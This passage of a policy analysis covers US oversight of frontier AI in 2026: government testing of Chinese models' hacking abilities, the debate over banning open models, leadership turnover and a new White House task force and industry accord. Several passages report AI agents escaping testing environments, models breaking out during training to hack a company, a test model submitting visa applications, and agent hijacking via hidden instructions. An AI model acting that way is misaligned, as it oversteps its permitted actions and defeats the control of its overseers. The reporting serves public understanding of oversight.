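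The measured lag also depends on when American companies release their models. CAISI's chart compared publicly released models, while Anthropic was already letting selected organizations use the more capable Mythos Preview. The gap between the best models in each country, released or not, may have been larger or smaller than eight months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the gap between American and Chinese models varies with the skill tested. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it matched an American model about six months old in overall ability and one about four months old in hacking. CAISI included Mythos Preview this time. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build.

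Private testers found a smaller gap than CAISI did. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results do not contradict CAISI's, because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills. But someone who read only one set of results could badly misjudge the American lead.

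CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It was better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the AI reads. CAISI ran its own downloaded copy, so people who use the model through Z.ai's service might get different results. Anyone who runs a copy can also remove its safeguards.

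CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with its formula, descriptions of its benchmarks and the computing budget for each test. The GLM-5.2 report also includes a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. Сизов, who reported that Commerce and NIST had not answered TechCrunch's questions, wrote that CAISI had said little about how it tests models, and NDTV wrote much the same, but that is too harsh for these two models.

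The complaint is much fairer about American models, because CAISI kept most of those results private. In *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, Whitford (2026) reported on July 8 that technology companies and policy groups were worried about opaque government assessments, and described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Commerce and NIST were already ignoring TechCrunch's questions 11 days before Fall resigned, so the vacancy does not explain their silence.

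### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, four days before Fall resigned. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, ranked it above the most advanced American models at some tasks, including building website interfaces. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it might be the biggest release of the year. Moonshot said Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

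CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a first test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. Those models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

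The institutes also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which means it can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once given initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

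Lutnick publicly cited the assessment as evidence that America was still ahead. The scores support that claim, but the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weaker Chinese model might therefore be more useful to a criminal without special access.

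### The case for and against restrictions

On the day of Fall's resignation, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese open models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a license.
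- Commerce could also use its powers over supply chains against the models.
- The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office could issue a warning that would discourage companies from using them.
- Trump could sign an executive order that let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Axios relied on unnamed sources for this history, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to its questions. One source expected a slower campaign instead of a ban, using procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies.

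Sacks had attacked the idea on X the day before, writing that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He argued that regulation should deal with security risks and not protect American labs from foreign rivals. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models.

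The companies' lobbying gives Sacks's argument some support. Reporter Amrith Ramkumar has covered American AI executives asking the White House to restrict access to Chinese models, according to his interviewer in PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*. Those executives would gain customers from a ban. But Sacks is a venture investor, and startups save a lot of money by using cheap models. Lindy, an AI startup, said in June that it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and would save millions of dollars. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that run open models, said excellent ones "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

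A self-interested argument for restrictions can still be correct. Ramkumar said the main worry was that Chinese models were close to being able to launch cyberattacks on their own. A developer can suspend a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Khanna cited a report in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. But American models have done similar things. Shortly before the PBS interview, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out during training and hacked another company.

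Supporters of restrictions also accuse Chinese developers of theft. White House officials said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported. They may be right, but Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so Fable's answers could probably have contributed only to the last stages of training.

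A ban would do little about the models already in use, because American companies could keep running the copies they have and criminals would ignore the rule. The first Just Security article proposed making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, Chinese or American. This would answer Sacks's objection, because the same test would apply to the closed labs. It would also give CAISI, or whoever did the testing, far more work and power.

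### What the administration decided

In the week Fall resigned, the administration defended open models and threatened particular Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but said covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

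The voluntary framework that followed Trump's June 2 order explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The article, dated August 5, described the question of Chinese models as "far from resolved". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

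Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies.

The next delay to a Chinese model came from its developer, Z.ai. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company announced on August 14 it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

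### What the turnover changed

Few accounts directly connect the departures to China. Straight Arrow News described Fall's exit and the debate over Chinese models in the same article but did not claim that one affected the other. Axios made the clearest connection, though about Krishnan rather than either CAISI director. It wrote that "key voices" against restrictions, such as Krishnan, had left while national security hawks had grown louder, which helped revive the push for a ban.

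That is plausible, since the officials who blocked the 2025 proposals could not do so again after leaving government. But Axios also named stronger Chinese models and new cybersecurity fears as causes, and both would have put pressure on Krishnan even if he had stayed. The August framework suggests his side still had enough support inside the administration to protect open models.

Khanna made the most direct claim about CAISI, telling Lutnick in August that the lack of a permanent director was dangerous while Chinese models were improving so fast and were perhaps only three to six months behind. He also complained that findings on propaganda and censorship were missing. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), a press release from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, linked this to the vacancy, describing the findings as having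 stopped "in the absence of permanent leadership".

Khanna was right that the government had lost useful information about censorship, but the dates indicate that a vacancy did not cause the loss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned about censorship in 2025, and CAISI examined it again that November in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The center had no publicly prominent director during either evaluation. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation came out about a week after Commerce selected Fall and covered only capability and cost. The GLM-5.2 report, released while he was in charge, also left out censorship.

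Little evidence suggests that the departures left CAISI without the expertise to test Chinese models. Its Kimi K3 assessment appeared three days after Fall resigned, and NIST lists a later CAISI publication on GLM-5.3. UK AISI shared the work on Kimi K3 and separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so American officials had another source of evidence. The White House may have lost more, because Krishnan and Sacks understood the open-model business and could challenge weak arguments for a ban before those arguments reached Trump.

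Unpredictable rules for American companies are a better-supported concern. The export controls on Anthropic had already prompted Sacks to warn in June about limits on American models. After Fall resigned, 张 wrote that frequent leadership changes increased the policy risk for AI companies and their investors. Whitford's report shows that companies were worried about secret assessments and poor coordination, not about who ran CAISI.

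The evidence that this uncertainty helped Chinese companies is weaker. Chinese models' weekly share of American use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models, had been above 30% since February, up from an average of 11% the year before. That increase came before any of the four officials left and months before the export controls. Lower prices explain the increase better, and Lindy gave cost as its reason for switching.

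The argument that turnover weakened American influence over international standards has the least evidence. CAISI represents American interests in this area, and a permanent director might carry more weight in negotiations than an acting one who also runs NIST. But Khanna, Axios and Straight Arrow News did not make this argument, and none named a meeting that CAISI missed or a standard on which China gained ground. The center also kept producing technical guidance. Under its new name, CAISSI, it issued a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for public comment until February 2027.

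## Who took over the work after July 2026

After July, the two most prominent vacant posts went to officials who already had full-time jobs. Arvind Raman became acting director of the AI testing center while running NIST, and in October Jay Clayton became AI czar while serving as Director of National Intelligence. No one had clearly taken over Sriram Krishnan's duties.

### An acting director and another new name

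By the start of November, Raman had been acting director longer than Burns and Fall together had held the job. There was no sign of a permanent appointment by early December.

The center was renamed CAISSI. On September 29, Trump signed an executive order to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), and the center was using the new term within two weeks. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the name could mislead people about CAISSI's work, which is testing models that companies already sell or are about to release.

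Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. When Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he also told it which risks to concentrate on, but no such instructions are known to have come with the 2026 name. The vocabulary also changed unevenly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general web page on AI, still lists an "AI Risk Management Framework" in its menu, though NIST last updated the page the day after Trump's order.

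### A plan to move CAISSI's leaders

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized an article in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Their names were not public.

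It is unclear whether the staff moved. The only source for the plan was one unnamed official, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce. The transfer may have happened without a public announcement, since none is required, or Commerce may have resisted it.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable in June shows why the White House might want these people nearby. Testers who worked for Kratsios and Cairncross could have told them within hours whether Amazon's finding was serious. Both offices had also lost expertise when Thomas Lind and Sihao Huang left for AI companies.

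But CAISI is small, and losing three senior people would hurt it. Raman would run a center whose most experienced staff answered to someone else. Critics who already feared officials would mute the center's findings would have more reason to worry if its leaders worked for the president's advisers. A temporary loan of staff, which is common in Washington, would do less lasting damage than a permanent transfer.

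The move would not give the testers any new legal power, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross can order a company to hand over a model. Still, Reuters described CAISSI as having a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Trump's June 2 order had not mentioned the center, so it had regained some influence by October.

### Who was in charge of Burns and Fall

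A senior Commerce official, however, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would put the invitation in about mid-April, close to the week when Commerce chose Burns and then replaced him with Fall.

If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted, neither director ever had full control of the center, because two White House officials, as well as Lutnick and the head of NIST, would have had a say in what it tested and published. That would help explain how the White House could restrict the center's publications in June, and why Senator Budd sent his complaint about the restriction to Cairncross and Kratsios without copying Fall.

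The arrangement may never have worked. The White House was still complaining about poor coordination in October, which would be odd if two of its officials had been helping to run the center since April. The Washington Post's sources also said that nobody had told senior White House figures about Burns's appointment beforehand. Lutnick may have made the offer after that mistake, to prevent another, or he may have made it earlier and the two men had not yet taken it up.

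Both unnamed officials had a motive to slant their accounts. The White House official blamed Commerce for the problems, and the Commerce official's account made Lutnick look cooperative. The invitation is believable because Kratsios and Cairncross could easily have denied it if it were invented, but there is no good evidence about what it led to.

The director's position was weak because no statute establishes the center or protects the director's authority. The commerce secretary could therefore invite two officials from outside his department to share control of the center, although the invitation had no result.

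### Baasch leaves and Clayton arrives

The clearest departure after July was Ryan Baasch's. He had carried on much of Sacks and Krishnan's work and was due to leave the White House at the end of September. It is unclear who took over the campaign against state AI laws from him.

Trump promised in September to create an "AI Force" and name a new AI czar. When Axios asked him later that month whom he wanted, he said, "I have somebody in mind." Asked about Clayton, who was in the room, Trump called him "a good man" and the choice "a good idea". Lotz and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Trump had been warming to Clayton and that Clayton took AI's security threats seriously.

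Trump announced the AI "Super Intelligence Force" on Sunday, October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put Clayton in charge of it. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, calls Clayton the new AI czar, the title Sacks had held.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He became intelligence director in the summer of 2026, after Tulsi Gabbard resigned in May. At his confirmation hearing he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat", and he has also described it as a national security issue. But he told CNBC that nobody who attended Trump's September meeting with AI executives should think an American pause in development was a good strategy. Sacks could have agreed, though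 he talked far less about threats.

### A czar with another job

Because of his main post, Clayton is not subject to the 130-day limit that Sacks cited when he stepped down. Unlike Sacks, he also has a large permanent staff and a job whose holder regularly answers questions from the congressional committees that oversee intelligence.

Clayton can also see secret intelligence about foreign AI programs, which should help him judge how close Chinese developers are to American ones. The NSA, one of the 18 agencies in the intelligence community, decides which models the June 2 order covers. Clayton sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and has a say in their budgets, but he does not command the NSA, whose director reports to the defense secretary.

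Clayton's biggest problem is finding time for AI. He had been intelligence director for less than three months when he took on the work, and the United States was at war with Iran for part of 2026. A crisis abroad will usually take priority over a dispute about how to audit a language model. Sacks also worked part-time, because he remained a partner at his investment firm, but all of his government work was about technology.

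As intelligence director, Clayton is likely to concentrate on hackers, spies and weapons. His office has much less experience with consumer protection, jobs or state law, which were a large part of the White House advisers' work. If he loses his main job, the government will probably lose its AI coordinator at the same time.

### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Clayton chairs the force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Kupor was previously a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm where Krishnan had worked.

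The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no authority from Congress. Its members can use the powers of their own offices, but the group cannot issue rules or give orders to cabinet secretaries.

Trump gave the task force a broad job. It would reach out to groups including consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on its charter that weekend. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relayed the Journal's article, the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Preventing "overregulation"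 is close to what Sacks and Krishnan had worked for.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted the charter, which started the 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the members also commissioned a study of AI risk from PCAST, the president's outside advisory council. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be civilian or harmful; and "model control and accountability".

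The commission gives Sacks, as co-chair of PCAST, a formal role in the new arrangement. He dismissed public fear of AI in September, so he is unlikely to push for an alarming report. The heads of Meta and Nvidia, both among the council's first members, would have a direct interest in the report's conclusions about accountability.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described how the leaders divided some of the work. Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed in September. Michael would build a system through which AI companies could warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The AI Action Plan of 2025 had given CAISI a part in the federal response to AI incidents, so Michael, a Pentagon official, was leading work that overlapped with the center's.

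The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They had no obvious penalty to impose, and no one at the October 15 meeting discussed new laws or rules.

Ferguson is an exception, because his agency can demand documents and take companies to court. By early October he had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. His powers give the force some leverage, but they could undermine Michael's reporting system, because a company may hesitate to report an escape to one vice chair if another could use the report against it. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots report safety incidents confidentially to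 NASA, which cannot take away their licenses.

The four leaders include no one from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and controls export licenses, or from the Treasury, which leads part of the work under the June 2 order. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Leaving out the main rivals may make it easier for Clayton to act as a neutral referee, but he will still need Trump or Wiles to back him when Lutnick or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagrees.

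### The White House accord

Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, five days before Trump announced the force. The White House now lists Musk's company SpaceX as the sixth party. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord had four commitments and no dates. On December 3 the companies met Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios and agreed on a timetable, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

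| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

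The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment, or whether they behave as their developers intend. The White House wanted them "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Ferguson was investigating an escape of this kind. CAISSI mostly tests for other dangers, such as a person using a model to hack a bank or make a biological weapon.

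The deadlines are easier to meet than they look. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The company needs minimum standards by the end of January, but it writes them itself. It only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting by then.

### Who checks that companies comply

The companies mostly check their own compliance. Each one chooses its auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. The government could most naturally follow progress through Clayton and Cairncross's working group, but the group cannot fine a company that misses a deadline.

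The accord creates no body to oversee auditors, and the list of commitments does not set qualifications for them. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their own auditors, but a federally created board inspects the larger audit firms and can punish them for poor work. The SEC supervises that board, so Clayton knows the system well. The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would fill part of the gap in the accord, but Congress was unlikely to pass it.

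Good auditors may also be hard to find. Few organizations outside the AI companies know how to test frontier models, and one of the best known, METR, is part of the FTC investigation. The auditors could face the same objection that ended Burns's time at CAISI.

The accord could still have some force if the companies make their promises publicly. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A company that advertised an outside safety audit and never arranged one might face a similar case, but only if Ferguson wanted to bring it.

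### January and December compared

| | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | CAISSI, under voluntary agreements with at least five developers; the NSA for hacking ability; company auditors still to come |
| Who coordinates | Sacks and Krishnan, with Kratsios's office | Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force, with Kratsios and Cairncross |
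| Who can compel | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Commerce Department, which used those controls in June; the FTC, through its investigation |

Testing expanded the most, through the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and through the NSA's new role under the June order. The testing agreements and the accord cover different companies. Microsoft agreed to tests but declined the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers known to have testing agreements in May.

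The public knows little more about the testing than it did in January. On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that agencies had designed under the June order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the system for reviewing frontier models "must be public" and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description of a hacking test could help a developer train a model to pass it or help an attacker. That does not justify hiding the basic rules, such as how long a review may take and who decides.

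Coordination became more formal, but it also involved more bodies. In June, senior officials with other jobs shared the work, and no one was clearly in charge. Clayton now has a mandate from the president and a deadline. But a company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model might have to deal with CAISSI, the NSA, Michael's reporting system and the accord working group. If the flaw led to an escape, the FTC might be interested too.

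The formal power to compel companies changed least. Congress gave the force no new powers, although Lutnick's use of export controls in June gives companies more reason to comply with any request the force makes.

### Advice for the force

Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research institute, published *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* three days after Trump announced the task force. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the NSA, which now tests models' hacking abilities. He argued that the industry could regulate itself effectively but that safety, security and public trust would require working with the government and others.

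Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. The idea resembles the White House's stalled summer plan and Demis Hassabis's July proposal. Clayton is unusually well suited to judge it because the SEC supervises FINRA, the brokerage self-regulator that Hassabis took as his model. Unlike brokerages, which cannot simply leave FINRA, Microsoft and Amazon were free to stay out of the accord.

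Nguyen's priorities also include the security of open-weight models. The accord does little to secure the most capable Chinese ones, because no Chinese company signed it and auditors in California cannot inspect developers in Beijing.

His third known priority, dialogue between the United States and China, could cover some of what the accord leaves out. The two governments might, for example, agree to warn each other about dangerous incidents, as American companies are supposed to warn Washington under Michael's system. Clayton's access to intelligence would help him judge whether China was complying. But Chinese officials may find it hard to treat the head of American intelligence as a partner on safety, and the State Department, which would normally lead such talks, is not among the force's leaders.
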